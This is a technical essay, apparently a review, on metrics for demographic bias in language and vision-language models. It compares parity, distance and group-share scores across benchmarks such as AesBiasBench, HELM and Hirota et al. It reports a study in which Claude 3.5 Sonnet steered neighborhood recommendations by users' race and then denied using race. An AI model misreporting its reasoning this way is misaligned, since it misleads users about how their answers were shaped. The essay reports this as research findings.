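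Zhong and colleagues measured how often a model given a respondent's demographic profile answered closer to the center of the respondent's group than the respondent did. Another real person from the same group, substituted for the model, did so about 50% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 81% of the time, even though its gap between groups was about the right size. The profile slightly raised GPT-5.1's average correlation with respondents' answers, from 0.584 to 0.613, so the better average score came with less individual variety. This is partly a limit of the profile, since a few demographic facts give a model little basis for predicting anything but the typical group member's answers. When the models received a conversation with the user instead of a profile, their average rate fell from 66% to 44%.

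Unrequested differential treatment can also do harm. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had chatbots recommend universities and neighborhoods to users who stated their race, hinted at it or gave no sign of it. Recommendations shifted toward places with more people of the user's race, even when the only clue was, for example, an organization the user mentioned. The paper compares this to redlining, the historical practice of denying housing and services to minorities outside certain areas of American cities. It adds that clues can mislead, since people of any race may enjoy Mexican food, for instance.

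The chatbots also tended to deny using race. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighborhoods to Black users and then denied that race had played a part, those neighborhoods averaged 17.1% Black residents, compared with 12.5% when users gave no sign of their race. Kantharuban and colleagues want models to disclose such influence, but the AesBiasBench prompts tell the model to use the identity only implicitly, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model would disclose it.

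### The case against parity

In the same experiment, when users gave no sign of their race, the recommendations resembled those for White users. The neighborhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended averaged 42.6% White residents by default and 42.4% for White users when the model denied using race. A model that gave everyone the default list would satisfy demographic parity and AesBiasBench's equation, but the list would suit White users better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that refusing to consider identity can therefore deny some users a service that others receive without asking. They still reject personalization as a general excuse for bias and want users to control when a model considers their identity.

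Other questions have answers that should differ by group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups the same. They suggest this is partly because it is easy to swap the group in a prompt and check whether the output changes.

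They divide fairness tests into three types. Descriptive tests cover facts, normative tests require a judgment based on stated values, and correlation tests don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Under this scheme, AesBiasBench is a correlation test when scored with IFD, because the prompt "As a female" doesn't specify whether the model should predict women's ratings or judge the photograph on its merits. AAS makes the test descriptive by supplying women's actual ratings as the correct answer.

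Wang, Phan and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half call for treating them equally. One legal question asks whether a baseball cap or a hijab is the head covering that a clothing store with a no-headwear rule may refuse to allow. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

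They calculate two scores, DiffAware and CtxtAware. DiffAware is the fraction of the "different" questions on which the model picks the correct group. CtxtAware is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of those picks and the "same" questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the "same" questions. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. Random guessing gives one-third on both.

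Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on earlier fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these. Prompts that told models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. Wang, Phan and colleagues warn that distinguishing between groups in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. Their results are evidence against using parity for every question, but they do not show that answers about taste in photographs should differ by gender.

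Parity also permits some plainly unfair treatment. Dwork and colleagues give three examples:

- An employer wants the most talented people and recruits from one field of study. In the majority group talented students choose that field, but in the minority group they choose another. The employer hires from both groups at equal rates and gets the wrong people from the minority.
- A firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later justify discriminating against the group.
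- An advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks people likely to want the product in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other.

A photo app could satisfy demographic parity by recommending equally many pictures to men and women, even if it chose them carefully for men and at random for women. Parity can also improve because a model's outputs become more uniform. When Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to their prompts, CDS fell by 33% for GPT Image-1, but the images within each group became more alike. The model's cars for men and women converged on one standard design.

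Dwork and colleagues propose instead that a model should treat similar individuals similarly. Someone must first set a distance d, from 0 to 1, for how much two people differ in ways that matter to the task. The TVD between their outcome distributions must then be no larger than d.

This rule can be applied to one photograph judged under two gender prompts. If gender is irrelevant, d is 0 and the two distributions must be the same. If human ratings justify a d of 0.05, a TVD of up to 0.05 is acceptable. The invented model's TVD over all images is 0.20, which cannot exceed the average of the TVDs for the separate images. If d is 0.05 for every image, the model must therefore break the rule on at least one. Whoever sets d must decide whether gender should count and put a number on how much.

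### Which baseline fits which use?

Comparing the groups with one another or with the pool makes sense for judgments that should be the same for everyone, such as whether a photograph is in focus. An analyst who knows the correct answers should also compare each group's outputs with them, since a model can be equally wrong for every group.

The no-identity output is a useful baseline for a developer who wants to know what will happen if a product starts adding user profiles to its prompts. It should not be treated as fair on its own, because it may already resemble the output for one group. The default prompt in AesBiasBench is also shorter than the others, so part of any difference may come from the extra words rather than the identity. Adding a prompt with a neutral opening, such as "As a viewer", would help separate the two effects.

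A chosen target suits cases where the model decides who appears, as in stories or stock images. The publisher has to choose between equal representation, a match with the local population or something else, and a score is meaningful only once the publisher has stated that choice.

Human ratings are the natural baseline when a model is used in place of an audience. The assessment and empathy tasks in AesBiasBench are close to this case because the model is prompted to respond as a member of a group. On those tasks, IFD is best read as a measure of how much the identity changes the model's responses, and judging whether that change is accurate requires a comparison with human raters. For a service that recommends photographs to a particular person, that person's own past ratings are a better option because they show individual taste directly.

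## What changes when a score asks which group receives an answer?

IFD compares the shares of each answer within a group, while NRD takes each answer and compares the groups' shares of it with an equal split. The bias scores in the language-model benchmark HELM and those that Hirota and colleagues use for vision-language models make the same comparison as NRD. These scores give extra weight to rare answers, and they are misleading if the baseline is an equal split but the groups had unequal numbers of prompts.

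### From one share to the other

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, turns shares within a group into group shares:

P(g | k) = P(k | g) × P(g) / P(k)

P(k | g) is the share of answer k within group g, P(g) is the group's share of all prompts, and P(k) is the answer's share of all outputs. Under the male prompt, 50% of answers were positive, half of the prompts were male, and 40% of all answers were positive. The male share of positive answers is therefore 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.40, or 62.5%. The same calculation gives a male share of 33.3% for negative answers.

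The same 20-point gap produces a more lopsided split for "negative" because it is the rarer answer. When the two groups are the same size, the difference between their shares of an answer is the gap divided by the sum of the two rates. That is 20/80, or 25 points, for "positive" and 20/60, or 33.3 points, for "negative". An answer given 1% of the time for men and 3% for women splits 25/75, so a two-point gap in rates becomes a 50-point difference in shares.

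Group shares are useful when a rare answer is serious. If a model called 1% of women and 3% of men "Suspect", a reader could easily overlook the two-point gap, but a 25/75 split makes the threefold difference hard to miss. Rates of 30% and 90% produce the same split, although that gap affects 30 times as many people. The split would exaggerate the problem for an emotion label that a photo app hardly ever uses.

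Much of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from how they average over answers. In the example, the TVD between the group shares and an equal split equals NRD's root for each answer (0.125, 0 and 0.167). Weighting each answer by its use (40%, 30% and 30%) gives an average of 0.10, which is also the mean TVD between each gender and the pool. These two averages always match when the groups are equally large.

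The scores from NRD, HELM and Hirota et al. instead weight every answer equally. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 96% of the time for both genders, "awe" 1% of the time for men and 3% for women, and "fear" 3% of the time for men and 1% for women. The mean TVD from each gender to the pool is only 0.01, but the three answers' average distance from an equal split between genders is 0.167.

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, found the same effect in Open Images, a photograph collection with nearly 20,000 labels. They compared the rates at which each label appeared in images labeled "woman" and images labeled "man". When they ranked labels by the difference between the two rates, every label in the top 100 appeared at least 6,104 times, and the labels most associated with women included "Happiness" and "Fashion". When they ranked by the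 ratio of the rates, no label in the top 100 appeared more than 10,551 times, one appeared only 15 times, and "Treggings" and "Boho-chic" were near the top.

Ranking labels by the ratio of group shares produced the same top 100 as ranking them by the ratio of rates, because by Bayes' rule the two ratios differ by the same factor for every label. Aka and colleagues warn that the ratio can become very large when a label has only one image for one of the genders. They prefer a version that also adjusts for how common the label is, which picked out both "Boho-chic" and the much more common "Long Hair".

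### Equal shares and unequal groups

The groups' shares of an answer depend both on how often the model gives that answer to each group and on P(g), the proportion of prompts each group had. Equal shares are therefore the right target only when every group had the same number of prompts.

Suppose a test has 900 prompts for men and 100 for women, and the model's answers have the same distribution for both. Men then account for 90% of the times each answer is given. The model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but its score against a 50/50 target is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups. An analyst can correct this by using the groups' shares of the prompts, 90/10, as the target, which brings the score to zero. Another way is to keep the 50/50 target and divide each group's counts by its number of prompts before calculating the group shares.

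The wrong target can also reverse the apparent direction of a bias. If the invented model kept its rates in this unequal test, it would give 180 negative answers for men and 40 for women. Women would have 18.2% of the negative answers but only 10% of the prompts, so the bias is against women. With a target of 50%, it would look like a bias against men, because men would have 81.8% of the negative answers.

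This happened in published work on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) counted an object as biased toward men if men made up more than half of the people pictured with it. By that test, 86.6% of the objects leaned male, with an average score of 0.65. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out that COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Since 71.2% of the images show men, an average of 0.65 is lower than expected if objects were unrelated to gender.

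In the clearest example, men's share of the oven images is 56%, so the 2017 measure treated ovens as a male object, even though ovens appear with men less often than chance would predict. A model trained on these images reduced men's share of ovens by 10 points. The measure counted this as a reduction in bias, although the model had strengthened the link between women and ovens.

The overall result was just as sensitive to how many images the model labeled as showing men. The model's measured exaggeration of the training data was 0.040 when it labeled 75.6% of the images as showing men. This score fell to 0.001 after Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model to match the true proportion.

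Li and colleagues start with equal groups, but a model can unbalance them by refusing more often for one identity. With one image type, if a model refuses half the images "as a female" and none for the other identity, an IFD of zero means that each answer is split 66.7/33.3 between the two identities. The NRD is then 0.167.

### HELM's word counts

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, compared 30 language models and used an influential version of the group-share approach. Its bias scores apply to free text, which has no fixed list of answers, so they are based on counts of words that signal a group. The gender lists have 20 words each, such as "she", "mother" and "niece" for women. The race lists contain White, Hispanic and Asian surnames, and there is no list for Black people.

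Demographic representation measures how evenly a model mentions the groups. Liang and colleagues add up each group's words across all the model's texts, convert the totals to shares, and compute the TVD between those shares and equal shares. Stereotypical association uses the same calculation but counts only the texts that contain a particular word, such as "mathematician". They repeat the calculation for each word in a list, for example a list of professions, and average the results.

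They illustrate both scores with four short texts, three of which mention a mathematician.

| Score | Male words | Female words | Group shares | TVD from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic representation | 5 | 2 | 71.4/28.6 | 0.214 |
| Stereotypical association of "mathematician" | 3 | 1 | 75/25 | 0.250 |

Most of the 0.250 reflects how common male words are across all four texts, since the TVD between the 75/25 split for mathematicians and the overall 71.4/28.6 split is only 0.036. The score can also miss an association. If 90% of a model's gendered words were male but those in texts about nurses split 50/50, "nurse" would score zero, although the share of female words would be far higher for nurses than for the model's other characters.

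Equal shares are a reasonable target for demographic representation if the aim is to mention men and women equally often. For stereotypical association, using the model's overall group shares as the target would separate association from representation. Liang and colleagues allow other targets, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that implements both scores, lets users compare the counts with a target they choose. The term "demographic parity" can also mislead here, because Dimgba and colleagues use it for a match between group shares and a chosen target, not for equal treatment of the groups.

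Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, used a score that does correct for an excess of male words and that inspired HELM's scores. It compares the share of words near female terms that are, say, "doctor" with the same share near male terms, after dividing each share by how common the gendered terms are. The shares already allow for the imbalance, so the formula as printed corrects for it twice. In a text with twice as many male terms as female ones, a word equally typical of both contexts would be scored as female.

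When the model decides who appears, the distance from a target can limit how far a survey result may shift. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) measures the TVD between the demographic make-up of an invented population and that of a reference population. If each demographic group would answer yes to a survey question at the same rate in both populations, a TVD of 0.10 means that the invented population's make-up can shift the overall result by at most 10 percentage points.

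HELM's counts don't show which way an association runs. A model may choose "he" because the character is a mathematician, or make the character a mathematician because he is male. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two directions separately for the COCO model, whose predictions raised men's share of the keyboard images from 70% to 83%. In images of men, the model found too few keyboards (0.20% of images instead of 0.32%), but in images with keyboards, it labeled too many of the people as men (78% instead of 70%). The error was in how the model recognized gender, so correcting its keyboard detection would not have helped.

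Liang and colleagues found that bias in the generated text was low on average and similar across models. They also warned that word counts are fragile, because writers may specify "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse". Among later HELM benchmarks, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) covers only capabilities, while the HELM Safety leaderboard tests bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions described in Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*.

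### Photographs as user information

Hirota and colleagues fix the group in advance. They present each photograph as the user's own and then make an unrelated request, so only the answer can vary. The photographs come from FairFace, which labels each face with one of two genders and one of seven racial groups. When the researchers compare genders, they match the two sets of photographs for race and age.

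They hold that an unbiased model's output should not depend on the user's demographics. They allow a model to ignore the photograph or to make a story's main character the same gender as the user, so they leave the characters' own demographics out of the score. But a face doesn't reveal what the user knows or likes. If a model gives characters different jobs in stories for men than in stories for women, they argue, it must be relying on a stereotype. They do not test age, because it would be reasonable to give a child simpler explanations.

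For each item, they calculate the group shares and the TVD from equal shares, then divide by the largest value the TVD can take:

TVD_norm = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − 1/n| / (1 − 1/n)

P(a) is group a's share and n is the number of groups. Multiplying the result by 100 gives the score. With two groups, the score is the difference between their shares in percentage points. The invented model would score 25 for "positive", 0 for "normal" and 33.3 for "negative", an average of 19.4.

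The three tasks use the formula as follows:

- **Story generation.** The model writes a short story about an imaginary person for each of 500 photographs per group. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts details such as the character's job, field of study, personality, education and family situation. P(a) is the fraction of all the stories with a given detail, such as the job "engineer", that the model wrote for group a. The score averages over details, then over these five kinds of detail.
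- **Term explanation.** The model explains 20 terms from each of six fields, including physics and music, for 100 photographs per group, or 12,000 explanations per group. Qwen3-32B then picks the most technical explanation from a set with one explanation per group. P(a) is group a's fraction of the wins.
- **Exam questions.** The model answers 100 multiple-choice questions in each of six subjects from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. P(a) is the group's accuracy divided by the sum of all the groups' accuracies.

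Equal shares are a sound target in all three tasks. The first two have the same number of photographs for each group, and the third uses accuracy rates, which do not grow with the number of questions.

Using a second model to read the outputs could introduce errors, but the checks are reassuring. Qwen3-32B agreed with human judges on 97 of 100 pairs of explanations. When two other models extracted the story details, the resulting scores correlated with the original ones at 0.96 to 0.99.

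### Bias in stories, explanations and exams

Hirota and colleagues tested 16 open models and four proprietary ones, and all 20 showed differences between user groups in every task they were scored on. In GPT-4o's stories, for example, software developers appeared mostly for male users. Across models, mechanics were more common for men and nurses for women, while lawyers were more common for White users and health workers for Black users.

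GPT-5 scored 14.53 for gender and 16.80 for race on stories. Its race score was the lowest of the 20, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower gender score, at 14.33. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender score, at 48.03. For jobs, InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.67, which means the average job split about 86/14 between the genders, and GPT-5 scored 18.87, a split of about 59/41. These averages count every job equally, however common it is, and a job that appears in only one story scores 100 even if the model has no bias.

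Proprietary models averaged 18.99 on stories, while open models averaged 29.29. Hirota and colleagues suggest that continued monitoring and updating after release may explain the difference, but they did not test this. An instruction not to judge people by race, gender or other physical characteristics had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lowering its gender score from 27.32 to 25.22.

Among the open models, the race score on stories rose with model size (correlation 0.72) and the gender score had little relation to size (correlation −0.18), so larger models were not consistently less biased. These results limit how far one can generalize from AesBiasBench, where IFD fell with size in the InternVL2.5 family.

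The average scores differed greatly by task.

| Task | Average score | What a score of 100 would mean for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Story generation | 27.23 | Every detail appears in stories for one gender only |
| Term explanation | 4.67 | The same gender always gets the more technical explanation |
| Exam questions | 1.48 | The model gets every question wrong for one gender |

Bias may increase as tasks become more open-ended, as Hirota and colleagues conclude, but these averages cannot establish it because the tasks compare different quantities with no natural common scale. For example, a job can easily appear for only one gender, but a model that can answer exam questions at all will hardly ever get all of them wrong for one gender and not the other.

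The term-explanation score ignores how much more technical the winning explanation is. The score would be 100 if men's explanations always had one more technical word than women's, but it could be zero if men's were sometimes much more technical and sometimes much less. Allowing ties in a small check barely changed the average (4.71 against 4.68), but the score still doesn't measure the size of the difference.

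The paper's examples are also hard to reconcile with its scores. Hirota and colleagues say that male users received the harder explanation 90% of the time in computer science. A 90/10 split would score 80, but no model scored above 17.54 for gender in that subject, so the 90% must come from a different calculation.

On exam questions, the score depends on the model's overall accuracy. If a model gets 80% right for men and 76% for women, the score is 4/156, or 2.6 out of 100. With accuracies of 40% and 36%, the same four-point gap would score 5.3. If the score used wrong answers instead of right ones, the first model's error rates of 20% and 24% would give 9.1. This is the rare-answer effect again, since a good model makes few errors and a small gap is large relative to them.

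Dividing by accuracy may also partly explain why models that did better on MMMU, a separate test of images and text, had much lower bias scores on the exam questions (correlations of −0.81 for gender and −0.84 for race). If these models were also more accurate on the exam questions, the formula would lower their scores even where the gap between groups was the same. Weak models can also get misleadingly low scores. Hirota and colleagues left three LLaVA-1.6 models out of this task because they were guessing almost at random, so their accuracy hardly varied between groups.

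The correlations between tasks are better evidence than the averages, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of either score. They ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, so a model's score on one task was a poor predictor of its score on another. Gender and race scores on the same task correlated more strongly, at 0.49 for stories, 0.60 for explanations and 0.93 for exam questions. Random variation in the scores could have weakened the correlations between tasks, but a developer still cannot assume that a model with a low score on exam questions will also write stories without stereotypes.

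## How do group size, group count and answer options change a score?

Hirota and colleagues divide each distance by the largest value it can take. IFD, NRD and most other disparity scores are not scaled this way, so their values depend on the number of groups, the number of answers from each group and the length of the answer list, as well as on the model.

### A group inside its own baseline

When the baseline is the pool, an analyst compares each group with a mixture that includes that group. A large group makes up most of the mixture, so it can hardly differ from it. The size of this effect follows from the definition of the pool. If group g supplies a share s of all answers, the pooled share of answer k is

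p(pool,k) = s × p(g,k) + (1 − s) × p(rest,k)

where "rest" means everyone outside the group. Subtracting both sides from p(g,k) gives

p(g,k) − p(pool,k) = (1 − s) × [p(g,k) − p(rest,k)]

Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so

TVD(g, pool) = (1 − s) × TVD(g, rest)

A group's distance from the pool is therefore at most 1 − s, and it reaches that maximum when the group shares no answers with the other groups.

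Suppose a model splits its answers across three options 60/30/10 percent when prompted "as a male" and 20/30/50 percent when prompted "as a female". The TVD between the two groups is 0.40. If 900 of the 1,000 answers come from male prompts, the split for all answers pooled together is 56/30/14. The male answers have a TVD of 0.04 from the pool and the female answers 0.36. The female answers look nine times as unusual only because the test had nine times as many male prompts. With 900 female prompts and 100 male ones, the two distances would swap.

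This problem caused a long dispute over how to measure school segregation in England, with schools in place of answers. The dissimilarity index compares pupils eligible for free school meals with all other pupils. The education researcher Stephen Gorard's alternative compares them with all pupils, eligible ones included. In *What Should an Index of School Segregation Measure?*, Allen and Vignoles (2006) point out that Gorard's index equals the dissimilarity index times the share of pupils who are not eligible.

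In 1995, dissimilarity was higher in the London borough of Tower Hamlets (0.26) than in Ealing (0.17), but Gorard's index was higher in Ealing (0.12 against 0.09). These figures imply that about 65% of pupils were eligible for free school meals in Tower Hamlets and 29% in Ealing, so the maximum possible value of Gorard's index was much lower in Tower Hamlets. In 35% of local education authorities, one index rose between 1989 and 1995 while the other fell.

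One solution is to give every group equal weight in the pool, either by collecting equal numbers of answers or by averaging the groups' distributions. Men and women in the example would then both score 0.20. AesBiasBench has equal groups by design, but it still compares each group with a pool that includes that group. Each gender's distance from the pool is therefore half its distance from the other gender, while each of five age bands is four-fifths as far from the pool as from the other four bands combined.

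Comparing each group with the rest of the pool gives 0.40 for both men and women, whatever the split. *On Measuring Segregation in a Multigroup Context* (Del Río and Alonso-Villar, 2020) shows that this equals dividing the distance from the whole pool by its ceiling, 1 − s. With three or more groups, however, the rest combines several groups, whose differences can cancel out. If three equally large age groups answer 60/30/10, 40/30/30 and 20/30/50, the middle group's distance from the rest is zero, although it differs from each of the others by 0.20.

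Pairwise comparison would find those differences, and it does not depend on group size. But the number of results grows with the number of groups, from one for two genders to ten for five age bands and 21 for seven racial groups. Del Río and Alonso-Villar call the procedure cumbersome when a study has many groups and covers several years or places. Comparing every group with one reference group, such as White people, takes fewer calculations, but it doesn't show how the other groups differ from one another.

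### From several groups to one number

A single score requires combining the groups' distances. The table below shows illustrative calculations in which one group always differs from the rest by a TVD of 0.40. In the last column, the other four groups all have the same distribution of answers.

| Way of combining distances from the pool | Two groups, 50/50 | Two groups, 90/10 | Five equal groups, one different |
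|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Plain mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.128 |
| Mean weighted by group size | 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.128 |
| Largest distance | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

If one group differs from the rest by a fixed amount, going from two equally sized groups to five raises the sum and the largest distance but lowers both means. IFD uses a sum, so one unusual age band out of five raises it 1.6 times as much as an equally large difference between two genders.

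The sum is the same for the 50/50 and 90/10 splits because two groups' distances from the pool always add up to the distance between them. With three or more groups, the sum also depends on the group sizes.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) lists several natural ways to combine disparities, including the largest gap and the mean over all pairs. With two groups, these all equal the plain difference, so a researcher who develops a score on two genders may not notice that the choice between them can change the score once a third group is added.

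*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) splits the calculation into two steps, first combining the groups' results for each answer and then combining the answers. At either step, squaring the gaps before averaging gives more weight to the larger ones. NRD squares the gaps across groups and takes a plain mean across answers. In their experiments, Han and colleagues instead add the gaps across groups and square across answers, to emphasize the answers with the largest disparities.

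A plain mean gives every group equal weight, however small. Weighting the mean by group size gives each answer equal weight instead, so a severe disparity affecting a small group barely changes the score. The largest distance suits an analyst who wants no group to be far from the others. Software and research often use the gap between the highest and lowest groups instead. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) traces that measure to Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses it to extend a two-group method to several groups.

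A score that takes the maximum across groups may hardly change when the worst-off group improves, because another group may take its place. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* has to account for a related problem, since the groups with the largest gap in the observed data may not be those with the largest true gap.

Some researchers multiply each group's gap by its share of the population before taking the maximum. A group with 1% of the answers and a gap of 0.80 then scores 0.008, less than the 0.010 for a group with 10% of the answers and a gap of 0.10. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) gives an example with 991 groups, in which the larger groups determine the result even though they may be a tiny part of the population. It proposes stating separately how large a gap is acceptable and what fraction of people may face a larger one.

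### The multigroup dissimilarity index

The size-weighted mean has a useful interpretation. Multiplying a group's distribution by its share of the answers gives the joint distribution, the fraction of all answers that fall into each combination of group and answer. The weighted mean can therefore be written as

Σ_g s(g) × TVD(g, pool) = ½ Σ_g Σₖ |s(g) × p(g,k) − s(g) × p(pool,k)|

The first product on the right is the observed joint distribution. The second is what the joint distribution would be if group and answer were independent, with the same group sizes and overall answer distribution. The weighted mean is the TVD between the two.

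For the invented model with answers of 50/30/20 and 30/30/40, the fractions of all 200 answers are as follows.

| Group and answer | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| male, positive | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| male, normal | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| male, negative | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| female, positive | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| female, normal | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| female, negative | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.10, so at least 20 of the 200 answers would have to change to match the expected table. This interpretation follows *On the index of dissimilarity for lack of fit* (Kuha and Firth, 2009).

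Each group's distance from the pool is at most 1 − s(g), so the weighted mean is at most

Σ_g s(g) × [1 − s(g)] = 1 − Σ_g s(g)²

This is also the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, come from different groups. It is 0.50 for two equal groups, 0.80 for five equal groups and 0.18 for a 90/10 split. Dividing the weighted mean by this ceiling gives the multigroup dissimilarity index. James Sakoda published the index in 1981, and Sean Reardon and Glenn Firebaugh derived it in a wider framework in 2002. The open-source *Source code for segregation.multigroup.multi_dissim*, by Cortes, Rey and Knaap, uses the same divisor. In the 90/10 example, 0.072/0.18 equals 0.40, the distance between the two groups.

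The index can reach 1 only if each group can have at least one answer that no other group gets. This is impossible for five age bands with only three answers ("positive", "normal" and "negative"). If the groups are the same size, the highest possible weighted mean is then 0.64 instead of 0.80, so the index cannot exceed 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80.

### Standardized and unstandardized indices

Segregation researchers have long disagreed about whether to divide an index by its maximum possible value. Allen and Vignoles favor an index that always runs from 0 to 1, because a value such as 0.09 is hard to interpret if the maximum varies from place to place. They accept, however, that Gorard's index can be read directly as the proportion of eligible pupils who would have to exchange schools to achieve an even spread.

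Gorard and his colleagues wanted an index that would stay constant if a recession raised the number of eligible pupils by the same proportion in every school. The dissimilarity index changes in that case because the recession also changes how the ineligible pupils are distributed. Gorard calculated both indices for secondary schools in England from 1996 to 2005 in *Does the index of segregation matter?*

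Standardizing a score for group size can greatly change how places rank. Del Río and Alonso-Villar measured how unevenly White women were distributed across 458 occupations in 51 large metropolitan areas of the United States. In Pittsburgh, a fairly low 27% of White women would have had to change occupation to match the overall distribution. But because White women were 42.3% of workers there, the highest possible score was only about 0.58. Dividing 0.27 by that maximum gives a standardized score of 0.47, the highest of the 51 areas. Across all the areas, the standardized and unstandardized scores had almost no correlation (−0.03). Del Río and Alonso-Villar recommend standardizing when group sizes differ widely, but they regard the debate as unsettled. Some researchers prefer certain unstandardized indices because they are easier to break down into parts.

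Standardizing by group size is easier to justify in a prompt-based bias test than in a study of a city. The tester chooses how many prompts each group gets, so that number has nothing to do with the model, whereas a city's group sizes are facts about the city. But when a model writes stories or generates images of people, the group sizes are part of its output, and standardizing would discard part of the result.

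Kuha and Firth propose a more thorough adjustment, which rescales the whole table so that its row and column totals match a benchmark while its odds ratios stay the same. This removes the effects of group size and of how common each answer is. Like group shares, the rescaled table magnifies gaps in rare answers. For example, with a yes/no question and a benchmark of equal totals, rates of 1% and 3% become about 36% and 64%.

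### Why longer lists lower IFD

The absolute gaps between two distributions add up to at most 2, however many answers there are. IFD divides this sum by the number of answers, so its maximum falls as answers are added. Suppose the tester replaces each of the invented model's three answers with two synonyms, and the model uses both synonyms equally often. The TVD between men and women is still 0.20, but IFD falls from 0.133 to 0.067.

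On PARA, the ceilings for perception and assessment (three answers) and for empathy (eight) follow from the most extreme answers that the identities could receive:

- **Gender:** The two identities never receive the same answer. The gaps from the pool add up to 1 for each identity, or 2 in total.
- **Age or education with eight answers:** Each of the five identities has its own answer. The gaps add up to 1.6 for each identity, or 8 for the category.
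- **Age or education with three answers:** Some identities have to share. The largest total is 6.4, when two identities share one answer, two share another and one has the third to itself.

For perception and assessment, the total is 2 + 6.4 + 6.4 = 14.8. Dividing by 3 × 3 (categories times answers) gives a ceiling of about 1.64. For empathy, the total is 2 + 8 + 8 = 18, and dividing by 3 × 8 gives a ceiling of 0.75.

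On PARA, multiplying IFD by the number of answers and dividing by eight gives the mean TVD from an identity to its pool. An IFD of 0.30 on perception corresponds to a mean TVD of 0.11, while an IFD of 0.20 on empathy corresponds to a mean TVD of 0.20. Answers therefore differ more between identities on empathy, even though its IFD is lower. This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that models are fairer on empathy, which relies partly on the lower IFD.

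The average TVD is smaller on empathy only if the empathy IFD is less than 38% of the perception score. Empathy is closer to zero as a fraction of its ceiling only if its IFD is less than 46% of the perception score. A longer list can reveal differences that a shorter one hides, such as "awe" for men and "amusement" for women, which a shorter list might both count as "positive". Dividing by list length counteracts this advantage.

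The effect is much larger with 52 answer options. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to reduce bias in models that assign photographs of people to occupations. Its printed formula takes the gap between two groups in how often a model predicts each occupation and averages it over all 52 occupations, so the score cannot exceed 2/52, or about 0.038.

Zhao and colleagues report scores from 9.55 to 11.72. If these are percentages, like the accuracy figures beside them, they are well above the maximum of 3.85%, so the printed formula cannot have produced them. The researchers may have calculated each gap only among photographs of people who have that occupation, which would fit their description of bias as a difference in accuracy within a class. Such gaps could average up to 100%. The scores may still be a fair way to compare the debiasing methods,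 but readers should not interpret them as average gaps in demographic parity.

### Why two identities can score higher than five

For one answer and one image type, NRD's root is largest when a single identity receives every instance of the answer. That identity's share is 1 and the others' shares are 0, so the squared deviations from 1/n add up to

(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1) × (1/n)² = (n − 1)/n

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a maximum of √(n − 1)/n for n identities, which is 0.50 for two and 0.40 for five. Summing over image types raises both maximums by the same factor.

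The difference is larger on tasks with three answers. Gender can still reach 0.50, but five age bands cannot reach 0.40, because at least two bands have to share an answer. If three bands share one answer and each of the other two has its own, NRD is only 0.32. The empathy task has eight emotions as answers, so every age band can have its own, which may be one reason Li and colleagues found especially high NRD scores on that task.

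Even scores far below the ceiling are hard to compare. The invented model answers "negative" twice as often for women as for men, which gives a root of 0.167. If a model instead gives an answer twice as often for one age band as for each of the other four, the root is only 0.067. Doubling the rate for two or three bands gives a similar root, at most 0.070. With five identities, each share is smaller, so doubling a rate changes it less.

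The higher NRD for gender is therefore weak evidence that gender matters more than age or education. A better comparison would calculate the TVD between pairs of identities from their group-conditional distributions, then compare the average TVD for gender with the average for age.

### Helping behavior in generated emergencies

The same problem affects a test of image generators. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seven models to generate 4,200 images of six kinds of emergency, such as an apartment fire or a fall on a subway platform. Three vision-language models labeled the person in danger and the nearest bystander, including whether the bystander was helping, and a majority vote decided each label.

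Their Demographic Bias Score (DBS) measures who appears when the prompt does not specify a group. It is the average absolute difference between the groups' shares and equal shares:

DBS = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/n|

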